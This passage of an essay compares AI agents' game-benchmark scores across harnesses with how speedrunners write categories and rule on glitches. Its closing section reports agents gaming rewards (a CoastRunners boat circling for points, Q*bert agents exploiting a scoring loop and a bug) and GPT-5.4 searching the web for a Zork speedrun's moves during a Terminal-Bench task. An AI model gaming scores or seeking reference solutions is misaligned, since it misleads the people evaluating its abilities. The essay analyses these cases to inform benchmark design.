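Mixing conditions can also reverse a ranking. On the official leaderboard, in the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Opus 5 scores 30.2%. Opus 5 also scored 96.2%, but on public games with a programming environment, while Astra's 62.7% came from semi-private games with only its notes. Comparing those two scores would put Opus 5 ahead by 33.5 points instead of behind by 32.5.

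A strong shared harness can also hide a difference between models. Opus 5 beat Sol by 22.5 points in Berman's set-up, but both scored 100% in Tycho.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

A Pokémon game takes much longer to play than ARC-AGI-3, and the existing streams all used different harnesses and even counted "steps" differently. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test, which began as a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference. In its Battling Track, agents fight one another in a simulator of Pokémon's two-player battles and receive a skill rating. In its Speedrunning Track, agents play Pokémon Emerald as fast as possible through 15 milestones, up to the defeat of the first gym leader, and the game keeps running while they think.

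To separate the effects of the harness and the model, Karten and colleagues describe each system by five features: the information it receives about the game, its tools, its memory, how it gets feedback on its own play, and any further training of the model for the task. They then vary the model and the harness in turn.

The model comparison tested five models in one shared harness. The harness has a path-finder, a store of knowledge and helpers that handle battles and puzzles, criticise the agent's play and check whether it has met its objectives. Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Both models used the same harness, so it cannot explain a gap this large, though some of the gap reflects how quickly each model responds. Sonnet's slowest run took about three times as long as its fastest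 under the same setup, so one run of a long game can establish little.

The harness had at least as large an effect. Without one, the models completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in conversations. Karten and colleagues also tried the coding harnesses Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, with tools for reading the game's state, pressing buttons and finding paths. These agents lost track of their progress, even with models that succeeded in the shared harness.

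The coding harnesses received the same information about the screen, map, team and bag as the shared harness, so poor perception is unlikely to explain their failure. They had no long-term store of knowledge and no critic, which makes memory and feedback likelier causes, but they also had fewer tools. Removing one part of the shared harness at a time would show which parts the models need.

One entry in the competition suggests that a good harness can make up for an older model. A team called Deepest used Gemini 2.5 Flash and finished in 2 hours 4 minutes, 20 minutes faster than the organisers' average with the newer Gemini 3 Flash. But its harness included a guidebook with advice for each milestone, such as which first Pokémon to choose, and pictures of buildings the agent had to find. Some of the time saved came from exploring less.

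The winning team, Heatz, finished in 40 minutes 13 seconds, about half the average human time of 1 hour 22 minutes. A language model divided the route into subgoals and wrote a script for each, and the team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improve on them. The resulting system plays one stretch of Emerald quickly, but its time is little evidence of how well a language model plays.

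### Harnesses that models write for themselves

Continual Harness, a later project that Joel Zhang also worked on, has the model revise its own harness, a job Zhang had done by hand for Gemini's Pokémon stream. The agent starts with little more than the game's controls. As it plays, it edits its prompt, its stored facts, its reusable programs (called skills), and its helper agents. A separate model call, the Refiner, regularly rereads the record of play and revises all four without restarting the game.

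In Pokémon, letting a model improve its own harness closed most of the gap between a minimal harness and one experts built by hand, according to the summary in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). But the weaker Gemini Flash-Lite stalled below 20%, so a model apparently has to be fairly capable for this to work.

Karten's *Continual Harness* reports a further test with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Continual Harness scored 20.54% at a cost of $774. The same model in Hermes, another harness that can save skills, scored 8.25% at a cost of $5,674. Hermes finished more levels, 70 against 64, but on those levels it averaged 15.3 times as many actions as the human baseline, so it earned little credit. Continual Harness averaged 1.48 times the baseline. It took 62% of its actions from saved skills, while Hermes kept rewriting similar programs and discarding them.

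The two harnesses also had different stopping rules, so their costs are less comparable than they look. A Continual Harness game ended when the agent used more than five times the human baseline on a level, or spent $100. Hermes could take up to 10,000 actions. The stricter rule saved Continual Harness money and kept its average action count low. It probably didn't inflate the score, since stopping early can only lose levels. Each harness played each game once.

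Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether a model's revisions make its own harness better, which a comparison between two harness designs can't show. Each model first used OpenCode, a general harness for programming, to build a complete program for playing ARC-AGI-3. After the program played five development games, the model received the program's code, scores, costs and a record of the play. It could then change anything or leave the program as it was. Each model had two chances to revise its program this way.

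All three versions also ran on 20 other public games, and the model never received those results. Lehmann and Vahdati ran the procedure three times for each of nine pairings of a model and an effort level. That made 27 series of three harnesses, each tested on 25 games, for 2,025 evaluations.

After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 on the unseen ones. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from -1.44 to 7.35, and the study could reliably detect only changes of at least about 6.5 points, so the revisions may have done nothing on average or may have brought a useful gain. Fifteen series improved on the unseen games and twelve got worse. The evidence is better that the models fitted their harnesses to the games they had seen, because the gains on the two sets differ by 5.62 points, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77.

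The average is small, but some changes were large. In one series, Sol revised its memory, its limits on actions and the way it presented the game to itself, and its score on the unseen games rose from 29.24 to 53.56. In another, it replaced a continuing chain of responses with independent calls and a limited set of notes. The cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18, and the score fell from 43.95 to 21.99. OpenAI had found much the same handicap in the official harness. Ten repeats of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of about 4 points, so luck is unlikely to explain changes this large.

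The models never chose to keep an existing version, and each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. If the experimenters had deployed whichever version did best on the development games, the average gain on the unseen games would have been 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. Only five series would have got worse. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test.

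A different experiment supports the idea that models revise well when a filter rejects their bad revisions. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models propose small edits to a minimal harness and accepted an edit only if it passed tests for lost abilities. Scores on unseen tasks rose for all three models on all three benchmarks of programming and computer tasks. Some of the gain may have come from starting with a minimal harness, which is easier to improve than a complete one.

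Lehmann and Vahdati also swapped some of the harnesses between models. Terra and Luna, two other versions of GPT-5.6, played no better in harnesses that Sol had built, so their own play was limiting their scores. Harnesses built by Anthropic's Sonnet stayed near the bottom even when Sol played in them, so the problem there was the harness. Astra scored between 92.6 and 97.6 in harnesses it had written. Opus 5's final harnesses averaged 39.95, although Tycho shows that the same model can reach 100 on those games.

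Opus 5 may have fallen short because its harnesses relied mainly on code written in advance and called the model only 14 to 18 times per game. Tycho makes roughly 600 to 1,060 calls and keeps the whole history available to the model.

### Contrary evidence from coding agents

Harnesses seem to affect scores much less on programming benchmarks. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses. Token use differed far more. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, the harness OpenCode used 1,147,740 tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as the 28,142 used by Goose.

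Both results are uncertain. With only 50 tasks, the interval around the 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18 points, so the true effect could be large. The 40-fold figure relies on token counts from the harnesses themselves, and Goose provides only a total. That total works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low for a harness that has to send the model instructions, a list of files and the conversation so far. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the harnesses count tokens.

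Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, provide better evidence because they also repeated runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of 447 tasks, the average scores of four models differed by 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. The costs of the three harnesses were within 10% of each other for some models but differed three- to fourfold for another.

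There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue responses that had been cut off for length. With a DeepSeek model, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. A developer who had tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how it performs with the other.

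An unsuitable harness may lower scores more as programming work gets longer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests chains of requests on the same code. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39 of 58 chains in the mini-SWE-agent harness, 34 in OpenHands and 31 in Codex CLI, which OpenAI makes for its own models. The largest difference is 13.8 percentage points, with an interval from 1.7 to 26.7. Each harness had one attempt, so these results only hint at such an effect.

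### When a harness matters most

The coding and game results are compatible if what matters most is whether the model can still access what it has learned. In coding tasks, the files record the work done so far, and all three of Liu and Han's harnesses let the model read and change them. Mini-SWE-agent doesn't manage long conversations and stops when the model's context is full, yet it scores about as well as the commercial products, presumably because most of these tasks fit in the context. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the rules a player has discovered exist only in its reasoning and notes, so removing the reasoning lowers the score far more there.

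Harnesses can also make a large difference to programming scores when one lacks something basic. Liu and Han cite a study in which a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In another study, better context management nearly doubled the score of a small model limited to 20,000 tokens of context. Both cases are more like the ARC-AGI-3 case than a choice between two working products.

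The benefit also depends on whether the model can use what the harness offers. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 12 video games and found that proprietary models gained from added steps such as planning and reflection, while open-source models gained little. *MNIST-PRO* (2026), in which an agent must recognise images it sees only in part, shows a similar split between two newer models. A harness with tools raised Gemini 3.7 Flash from 68% to 88% on the easier level and from 38% to 63% on the harder one. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 31% on the easier level with the harness and 35% when it simply received the images.

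A harness is therefore likely to matter most in a long game whose rules the player has to discover, when the model can work out the rules but loses them unless the harness preserves them. GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness fits that description closely. In such cases, the choice of harness can affect the score more than the difference between two generations of models. When two coding harnesses both keep the conversation and let the model run commands, a gap of a few points between them is often no larger than the gap between two runs of the same harness.

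## How speedrunners write categories and decide which glitches to allow

The misleading ARC-AGI-3 comparisons were possible because nothing kept scores from different harnesses and task sets apart. Speedrunners use categories to separate runs made under different rules. A category's rules cover the goal, the timing method, the allowed glitches, the game version, the machine, the controller and the evidence a player has to provide. Many of these rules began with an argument over one trick.

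### The parts of a category

Speedrun.com's *Moderation Rules* require every category to specify when timing starts and ends. In Super Mario 64, a 3D platform game for the Nintendo 64, players start the clock when they switch on or reset the console, according to Ukikipedia's *RTA Guide/Timing Guide*. Some recordings don't show that moment clearly, so the game's moderators decided to start timing console runs at the first frame of the opening logo, with the clock already at 1.33 seconds, according to posts by the moderator minikori.

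A category's goal may be to finish the game, collect a certain number of objects or complete a list of quests. Players may usually use any glitch that the rules don't specifically ban. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Leaderboard Rules* set this default for the whole Zelda series of adventure games and encourage players to use glitches, though the site no longer accepts new runs.

The choice of version and machine can decide which routes are possible. ZeldaSpeedRuns lets players pick any supported release, even though some have higher frame rates, less text or glitches that others lack. In The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, originally an N64 game, the fastest route worked for three years only on the copy sold for the later Wii console, because it depended on a bug in how the Wii emulates an N64, according to GamesRadar+'s *Zelda*. In another category of the game, the ten fastest players all use a third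 console, the GameCube, as Scott notes in *Ocarina of Time Speedrun Gets a Route Refresh* (2024).

Emulators let people take part without an old console, but they don't always copy its speed exactly. *Changes to emulator rules* (2022) describes how Ocarina players compromised by rejecting any emulator time within 10% of the record. If the record is one hour, an emulator run has to take longer than 66 minutes. Beginners can still join the leaderboard, and doubts about emulation never affect its top places.

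Ocarina's controller rule allows "one controller with one analog mapping per controller port" and forbids changing the set-up during a run. An analog mapping determines how control stick movements translate into directions in the game. Players normally submit a video as evidence. In very competitive games, speedrun.com also lets moderators ask for more evidence, such as a long recording of many attempts.

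### Super Mario 64: five star counts

Super Mario 64 has 120 stars, and the player normally needs 70 to reach the final fight against Bowser. Glitches reduced that number to 16, then to 1 and finally to 0, according to TASVideos' *Super Mario 64* page.

The number 16 comes from a rabbit called MIPS, who appears in the castle basement once the player has 15 stars. A player who carries MIPS can slip through a door that normally opens at 30 stars, a trick called the MIPS clip. The sixteenth star moves a submarine that blocks the way to the second Bowser level. Players later got through the door without MIPS by using the *backwards long jump*, or BLJ, in which Mario builds up enormous speed by repeatedly jumping backwards. They then needed only the star that moves the submarine, and eventually they got past the submarine without it.

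Each discovery gave players a faster way to finish than the older route, but they kept the older routes as categories. According to Ukikipedia, the rules of the 120-star category don't restrict glitches. Restrictions are unnecessary because a player who skips a door still has to collect the stars behind it.

In *Question about category rules*, a thread on the game's forum, a player pointed out that the rules for the smaller star counts would let somebody collect all 120 stars and submit the run as a 1-star run. The player wanted the 16-star rules to require the MIPS clip. Another player replied that requiring a technique removes the incentive to look for a better one, while banning unwanted techniques leaves room for discoveries.

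The reply is convincing, partly because the gap is harmless. Collecting extra stars takes time, so a 120-star run would rank poorly on the 1-star board. The rules also have a good-faith clause against exploiting technicalities in a way "contrary to the spirit of the category".

The 70-star category's complete ban on the backwards long jump is harder to defend. A separate rule already forbids skipping the star requirements. Players may still use other large glitches, including one that takes Mario through a wall with a bomb, even though one player in the thread described the category as a fast run along the path the designers intended. Another player said that people often ask about the ban and never get a satisfying answer. Lifting it would change a 46-minute run by about five seconds, too little to justify a second leaderboard. The ban seems to survive mainly as a tradition, which has some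 practical value because it keeps new times comparable with old ones.

The leaderboards also separate runs on the N64, emulators and Virtual Console, Nintendo's re-release for later consoles. Emulators and Virtual Console load faster and avoid some of the N64's slowdown. *Singlestar, Minigame, and All Coins Rules* accepts only N64 runs in single-star contests, where a fraction of a second decides the order.

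### Ocarina of Time and arbitrary code execution

An ordinary player takes about 30 hours to finish Ocarina of Time (Digital Trends, *How Zelda*). The speedrunner Torje Amundsen worked for four years to bring the Any% record just below 17 minutes, and held it for six months (Kotaku Australia). In February 2020, Lozoots finished in 9 minutes 56 seconds by jumping from the first village straight to the credits (Nintendo Life, 2020). By August 2024, the record was 3 minutes 47.9 seconds.

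These times depend on *arbitrary code execution*, in which a player makes the console run instructions the player has arranged. A console stores everything as numbers, including the player's name, Mario's or Link's position and the game's own program. If the console starts reading the player's name as part of the program, it will try to run whatever instructions those numbers represent.

The Ocarina runner dannyb told Digital Trends that the player always has to control part of the memory well enough to write instructions there as numbers, and has to redirect the console to that place. In Ocarina, the name the player enters for a new game can supply the instructions. For the redirection, players use *stale reference manipulation*, or SRM, which they discovered in 2019. The game keeps a reference to an object after removing the object from memory. When it later updates the object's position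 or angle, it overwrites whatever has taken the object's place. The player chooses the new numbers by standing in an exact spot and holding the control stick at an exact angle.

Speedrunners allow this technique in Any% but ban it in the other main categories, where it could have replaced every other route. The ban is meant to "preserve the uniqueness which brought those categories to life", as dannyb put it. A 100% run on TASVideos, for example, excludes SRM and requires the player to defeat Ganon, the final boss, so a jump to the credits doesn't count.

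The previous Any% method also kept its own category, called "Defeat Ganon No SRM". In February 2024 it had 1,135 recorded runners and was the game's most competitive category, according to Scott in *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes* (2024). Most of the competition apparently stayed with the kind of play people already enjoyed. With only one leaderboard, the community would have had to either ban an impressive discovery or make those players' times irrelevant.

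### Why "glitchless" is hard to define

Everybody agrees that arbitrary code execution is a glitch, but smaller tricks are harder to classify. A Super Mario 64 guide on TASVideos defines glitches as actions that abuse the game's mechanics and tricks as actions that don't, but notes that these definitions apply only to that page. The definitions also don't specify what counts as abuse.

The designers' intentions don't settle the question either. According to The Gold Split's *Week #51*, Kazuya Takahashi, the director of the 2025 game Donkey Kong Bananza, said his team had left players free to skip parts of the story in ways it hadn't planned. Fujinuma and colleagues cite work by the game scholar Scully-Blaker on how speedrunners can understand a game more completely than the people who built it. Developers have removed some of the exploits speedrunners found and deliberately kept others.

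Ocarina players settled the matter by voting on a list of banned techniques. An early version came from Japanese players, according to ZeldaSpeedRuns. The current introduction reads, "These rules are not perfect, but they are the current standard."

Glitchless Any%, the more permissive of the game's two main glitchless categories, follows the principle "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends" (quoted in SwordlessLink, 2023, *Submission #8036*). A player may therefore leave the map and skip a major part of the game, as long as every step uses a permitted technique.

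The category's rules allow or ban a technique regardless of how much time it saves, so a large shortcut can be legal while a smaller one is not. On Death Mountain, the player can legally bypass a long climb by walking along a seam at the edge of the level. In the Shadow Temple, the player can skip a short introduction by dropping a bomb on the boss Bongo Bongo from the room above, but this is banned. The boss starts so far below the player that the game hasn't yet updated it, and its vulnerable areas are still at the default coordinates, where the bomb can hit them. The rules ban the use of objects in that state.

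Many people would reasonably call the walk up Death Mountain a glitch too. A second category, Glitchless All Main Quests, is closer to that view. SwordlessLink explains in *Submission #8267* (2023) that it aims for an experience that "feels like a glitchless category". It requires the player to complete the main dungeons and several quests in between. An older list on ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Ocarina of Time* page shows that the boundary has moved in both directions.

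| Technique | Older list | Glitchless Any% | Glitchless All Main Quests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching stab that repeats the damage of the last attack | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Passing through a solid wall | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Going out of bounds | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Putting on hover boots after an explosion to keep its speed | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Switching weapons to skip the owl's speeches | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
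| Opening underwater chests in iron boots | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

"The glitchless record" means little without the name of the category, because the two definitions lead to very different times. In early 2023 the human record was 2 hours 12 minutes in Glitchless Any% and 3 hours 36 minutes in All Main Quests. Some of the 84-minute difference comes from the additional quests rather than the banned techniques.

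The older list also banned some results, such as getting a certain item without the usual tool. Moderators can easily spot a banned result in a video, but banning a result also rules out fair ways of achieving it that nobody has discovered yet. Banning techniques avoids this problem, but violations are harder to judge. Under the current rules, players who aren't sure whether something counts as passing through a wall should contact a moderator.

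No list of allowed and banned glitches covers every trick, so each list needs a default for the rest. On the older ZeldaSpeedRuns list, a questionable technique that the list doesn't allow is "probably banned". In one ruleset on the OoT Randomizer Wiki, which covers a version of Ocarina that shuffles the items, a player may assume that an unlisted technique is legal unless it breaks one of the stated bans. Leaning towards a ban protects the character of the category, but players can't be sure that a new technique will count. Allowing unlisted techniques gives them that certainty, but only until somebody finds one that ruins the run.

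### From a crash to a ruling

Players often find new glitches by accident. On 13 March 2025, LuigiSidekick, a player who wasn't a speedrunner, posted a clip of Super Mario Bros.: The Lost Levels, the 1986 sequel to Super Mario Bros., crashing on a Nintendo Switch. According to The Gold Split's *Mario's Next ACE* (2025), a speedrunner called Simplistic6502 reproduced the crash in an emulator about two weeks later and looked for the cause.

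The game has six places in memory for objects such as enemies, coins and fireballs. The next two bytes hold the location in the program where the game continues at the end of a room. If the player can make a seventh object appear, it overwrites those bytes. Normally the game would clear some of the six places first, but holding B and Select on a second controller prevents this.

Almost any seventh object crashes the game, so players have to position fireballs precisely enough that the two bytes point to the part of the program that shows the credits. Mario then dies in lava, the room ends and the credits appear.

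Players discussed the effect openly on the community's chat server and improved on each other's findings daily. They first recreated it artificially, then built a tool-assisted run around it, and finally looked for a version that a person could perform. Three players found one, and Niftski, one of the three, used it in a complete run that beat his previous record by more than 12 seconds. The best players finish the game in under eight minutes.

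The community needed a ruling only then. It could accept the glitch in Any%, create a separate category without it, or ban it from Any% and give it its own category. The Gold Split expected the leaderboards to split unless the trick became easy enough for most players to adopt.

Tool-assisted players had the same debate. On TASVideos, one expert argued strongly for a standalone category because touching the final axe and rescuing the princess is a different goal from jumping to the end. The argument didn't depend on the small amount of time saved. This approach is sensible because runs with different goals are hard to compare even if their times are close.

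The Gold Split called the method unlikely to spread to other Super Mario Bros. games. threecreepio, who had worked on the Lost Levels glitch, then investigated the original game and was confident that code execution was impossible there. But in April 2026, Polygon reported that a team led by the speedrunner Kosmic had found a way to do it. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026) adds that the glitch can take the player to any level in the game. Kosmic also played back the tool-assisted version on original hardware at least three times, though not every attempt succeeded.

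The setup needs so many exact inputs that using it to reach the ending still takes longer than playing normally. A slower route can't take the Any% record, so moderators have little reason to hurry to decide whether to allow it. Kotaku expects players to give the setup a separate category if somebody makes it faster.

Metroid Dread's moderators proposed changes, discussed them and voted internally, according to *Metroid Dread Leaderboard Governance Omnibus (2023-1)* (2023). They reviewed several months of submissions before moving one technique to its own leaderboard. This let them judge how the technique affected real runs, but it left players uncertain in the meantime.

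Moderators for the platform game Celeste considered how much of a run a new skip would change. In single-chapter runs, the skip altered most of the level, so they created separate leaderboards with and without it. In full-game runs, it affected only a small part, much like an ordinary choice of route, so they left those leaderboards unchanged.

Speedrunners can ban a technique for reasons unrelated to whether it is a glitch. In August 2025, Donkey Kong Bananza players discovered that they could stay in the air indefinitely by pressing buttons very fast, which one runner preferred to do at about 11 inputs per second. The technique strained players' wrists, excluded people who couldn't keep up the rhythm and turned much of the game into a straight flight to the end. In a community vote, a large majority voted to ban it from the main category, which still allows the Juice Boost, a much clearer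 glitch that can send Donkey Kong through walls.

### Controllers and other equipment

A rapid-fire or "turbo" controller presses a button repeatedly while the player holds it down. Speedrun.com's general rules ban these controllers unless the rules for a particular game allow them, in which case the leaderboard should normally record which runs used one. ZeldaSpeedRuns says it bans them to prevent players from gaining an advantage through extra functions in unofficial controllers. It also bans most physical tampering with the console, such as tilting the cartridge in its slot. Players may still choose a more comfortable controller or remove the springs from its shoulder buttons.

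Other bans cover button combinations that the original controller physically prevents. A player can't press left and right together on a normal direction pad, but modified controllers and keyboards can allow it. In Super Mario Bros., pressing both lets Mario accelerate faster and makes another glitch possible, as CyanBeast1, TomasPlays and colleagues explain in *Submission #10772* (2026). People therefore compare human records with a tool-assisted run that never presses both directions. When Niftski set a record of 4:54.948 in 2021, the tool-assisted run took 4:54.265, according to *The 4:55 barrier broken in Super Mario Bros* (2021).

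Remapping a controller's buttons is a closer case. Some Super Mario 64 players assigned buttons to exact stick angles, which made one trick easier. At first minikori wanted to allow this because the trick saved little time and mattered only to very good players, and because emulator users could already do the same. After talking to other players, minikori came to oppose it, arguing that speedrunners should look for improvements inside the game, not in modified hardware.

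This principle would have excluded players who need an unusual controller, so minikori proposed a compromise. Players could change the button assignments but had to keep them for the whole run, and they couldn't give two buttons the same function. These rules let players adapt the controls to their hands and equipment, but not switch to a special layout for each difficult trick.

In 2024 Ocarina players had to apply a similar rule to the Wii U, a successor to the Wii whose main controller contains a screen. They had found a way to perform the credits glitch on it. A rubber band could hold the main controller's stick at the required angle while the player used a second controller for the rest of the run. At the right moment, the player pressed a button that made the console read the main controller again.

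Scott points out that the second controller broke the one-controller rule, though the headlines focused on the rubber band. Supporters replied that the console was designed to work with several controllers, which is a reasonable objection because the players hadn't modified anything. But the trick replaces one of the hardest inputs in the route with a single button press, which the controller rule seems meant to prevent.

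### Too many leaderboards and disputed votes

If every difference between runs created a separate category, most players would have no one to race. According to The Gold Split, one modified version of the game Baldi's Basics has 11,943,936 leaderboards on speedrun.com and no runs. Each optional setting multiplies the number of leaderboards, so 23 settings with two choices each would produce more than eight million.

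Communities have several ways to limit this. Cook and colleagues explain that categories usually become official only when several players want to compete in them. Speedrun.com loosely recommends separate subcategories for runs that aren't directly comparable, and labels for smaller differences so that players can sort the runs on one leaderboard. Super Mario 64 players keep unusual challenges on a separate page of category extensions. One idea among Ocarina players is a trial month, in which a new category must attract a few runs from different people before it becomes permanent.

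Under Speedrun.com's rules, a leaderboard belongs to its community and moderators curate it. The site's staff prefer not to intervene in disputes about a particular game, though they may replace moderators who no longer represent its players. Under the rules, a vote of 51 to 49 may not count as a clear consensus, because the leaderboard shouldn't change every time opinion shifts slightly.

A large majority doesn't guarantee an accepted result either. In October 2025 the Super Mario Bros. moderation team voted 8 to 1 to let players swap between a keyboard and a controller during a run, under certain conditions. Niftski then used this method to match the tool-assisted times in individual levels. In February 2026 the team voted 14 to 2 to ban it, as Kotaku's *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunner Claims He's Being Sabotaged* (2026) reports.

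Niftski accused averge11, who held the Any% record at the time, of rigging the second vote to stop him. Neither player was an official moderator, but both could vote as informal consultants. According to Kotaku, averge11 urged members to support the ban and got the vote closed before several of them had taken part. Niftski also alleged that another consultant, an expert on controllers, was kept out of the discussion until the vote was over. In response, averge11 offered no excuse for some of the behaviour but said it was "never the point".

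The missing votes alone probably didn't decide the result, since the opponents would have needed 12 more to tie. Pressure on the people who did vote could have mattered more. There are good arguments for the ban, which resembles Ocarina's one-controller rule and minikori's proposal. But the moderators had cited Niftski's progress as a reason to reconsider, so even a fair vote would have looked like a decision about one player. They could have avoided much of that suspicion by settling the rule before anyone's record depended on it.

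Niftski took the Any% record later that year. PlayGround.ru's *В двух кадрах от абсолютного идеала* reports that he finished in 4:54.299 during a Halloween stream, two frames slower than a perfect time.

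## Exploits inside the game and outside it

Speedrunners argue mostly about tricks inside the game. An agent can also take shortcuts through its harness, an internet connection or the scoring program. How much we can still learn about the agent from a high score depends largely on where the shortcut acts.

The corridor game has other possible shortcuts besides the glitch in the wall, the map file in the harness and the falsely counted finish. An agent could let an enemy's blow knock it towards the door, which uses an intended mechanic in an unusual way. It could also predict the game's random numbers and cross when no enemy will appear, or follow a route from a guide.

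### Intended mechanics used oddly

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case. Researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal racing benchmark.

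The agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back, while it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It never finished the race but scored 20% more on average than human players.

The game had not malfunctioned. The score is good evidence that the agent could steer and time its turns, but no evidence that it could win a race. Google DeepMind (2020) later described the points as an extra reward for guiding the agent along the track. By OpenAI's account, however, they were the game's own score, so the mistake was using it to measure racing.

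*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports similar behaviour in Atari games. The agents were trained with evolution strategies, which make many randomly altered copies of a neural network, let each copy play and combine the best ones. In Q*bert, where the player hops between platforms, one agent jumped off the edge whenever an enemy was next to it instead of completing the level. The enemy followed and died, and the points for the kill earned back the life the agent had lost, so it could keep repeating the trick.

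In another game, Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then waited where new enemies appear and killed them for points. However, it could not tell when the invincibility ended.

TASVideos forbids endless scoring loops that delay completion, even in its highest-score category, so it would reject both the boat's circles and the Q*bert trap. A benchmark can avoid such loops by scoring completion time, as SpeedrunBench does, but this also rewards players for skipping most of the game.

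### Glitches reached through legal inputs

A second Q*bert agent from the 2018 experiments found a bug. After completing the first level, it hopped between platforms in a seemingly random order. For reasons unknown to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the game did not move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms started to blink, and the agent collected close to a million points before its time ran out.

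They tested the finished network in 30 games, each with a slightly different start. In 22 of them it failed to exploit the bug and scored poorly. The average was 263,242 points, but no game can have ended near that score, since about eight scored close to a million and the rest far less. Two other agents trained the same way averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points.

The result shows that ten hours of training on 400 processors could find a very large reward by chance, but not that the network understood the bug or could find another one.

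The Lost Levels players reproduced a crash, worked out its cause and built a route around it. An agent that deliberately found a glitch this way would show real skill at exploring and reasoning, while one that had read about the glitch in training would show only that it can carry out a difficult sequence of inputs. Both would get the same time, so a reader needs the record of play to tell them apart.

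### Predicting the game's luck

NetHack is an old game that creates a new dungeon for each attempt, and death is permanent. To win, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon, carry it back up and offer it to a god. Chance affects almost everything on the way.

Like most games, NetHack uses a formula to decide chance events. The formula starts from a number called the *seed* and produces a sequence that looks random but is always the same for the same seed. A player who knows the seed and the current place in the sequence can predict what will happen next.

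According to NetHackWiki's *Random number generator*, a player called Adeon demonstrated this on a popular public server in 2009 and could gain unlimited wishes. The server took its seeds from the clock. Its operators switched to unpredictable seeds, but there were still only about 4.3 billion possible seeds.

In 2019 a bot called SWAGGINZZZ took advantage of that. *SWAGGINZZZ*, a write-up by its makers Aransentin, Breggan, Hampe and Pellsson, reports that it won on the same server in 7 minutes 15 seconds and 2,087 turns. The makers had calculated what a new character would carry under each seed, so the character's possessions revealed the seed. The bot then tried each stage on a local copy of the game until the random outcomes were favorable. In one stage it made a fixed series of jumps without checking its surroundings. A person played part of the opening, which took up about six of the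 seven minutes.

The win is good evidence of the makers' programming skill but very little evidence of skill at NetHack, where much of the difficulty comes from not knowing what will happen next. The time also doesn't show how many attempts the win took. When the local copy stopped matching the server, the makers quit and started again under a new name so that other players wouldn't get suspicious.

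*Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that a patch soon removed the trick, though SWAGGINZZZ's run is still the server's fastest win. The paper also reports that GPT-6 Astra has since won NetHack, but narrowly, with a lucky seed and one of the easier characters. If the number of attempts is known, a win like that is better evidence of skill than SWAGGINZZZ's record.

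Manipulating luck is a normal part of tool-assisted play. TASVideos has a NetHack run that wins in 2,071 turns, 16 fewer than SWAGGINZZZ. Its makers chose the date and time on the computer's clock to get a good start. Since the site is for tool-assisted runs, viewers know what kind of result they are looking at.

### Knowledge from guides, the web and source code

Human players are free to study a game before they play it. Speedrunners learn each other's routes, and Ryan and colleagues call reading NetHack's source code "practically a rite of passage" for its devoted players. A model gets much of the same knowledge from training. This knowledge is a problem mainly for benchmarks meant to measure discovery.

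Fujinuma and colleagues looked for this effect by pairing Pokémon Blue with Tuxemon, a much less popular open-source game of the same type. They gave ten models a slow run of each game and asked them to reach the first gym faster. The models' rankings on the two games had a correlation of -0.18, so doing well on Pokémon Blue did not predict doing well on Tuxemon. The researchers consider this consistent with memorised knowledge of Pokémon.

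It is weak evidence, because there were only ten models and none shortened the Pokémon run by more than 1%. Their order on that game could be mostly chance. A more suggestive result is that every model submitted at least one improved Pokémon run, while four of the ten never submitted a run that reached the Tuxemon gym, though Tuxemon may just be harder to edit.

An agent with an internet connection can also look for the answer during the test. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin of Poolside, a company that trains coding models, describes an example from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. In one task, the agent must extract the player's moves from a video of the text adventure Zork I. About 20 minutes in, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness searched the web for the commands used in a 2:53 speedrun of the game. One of its searches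 was limited to speedrun.com.

Adams and colleagues count this as a search for the reference solution. They don't report whether the agent found the moves or whether its attempt passed, so we can't tell whether it gained an undeserved point. Cutting off the internet would have prevented the search but also made the task impossible, because the agent has to download the video.

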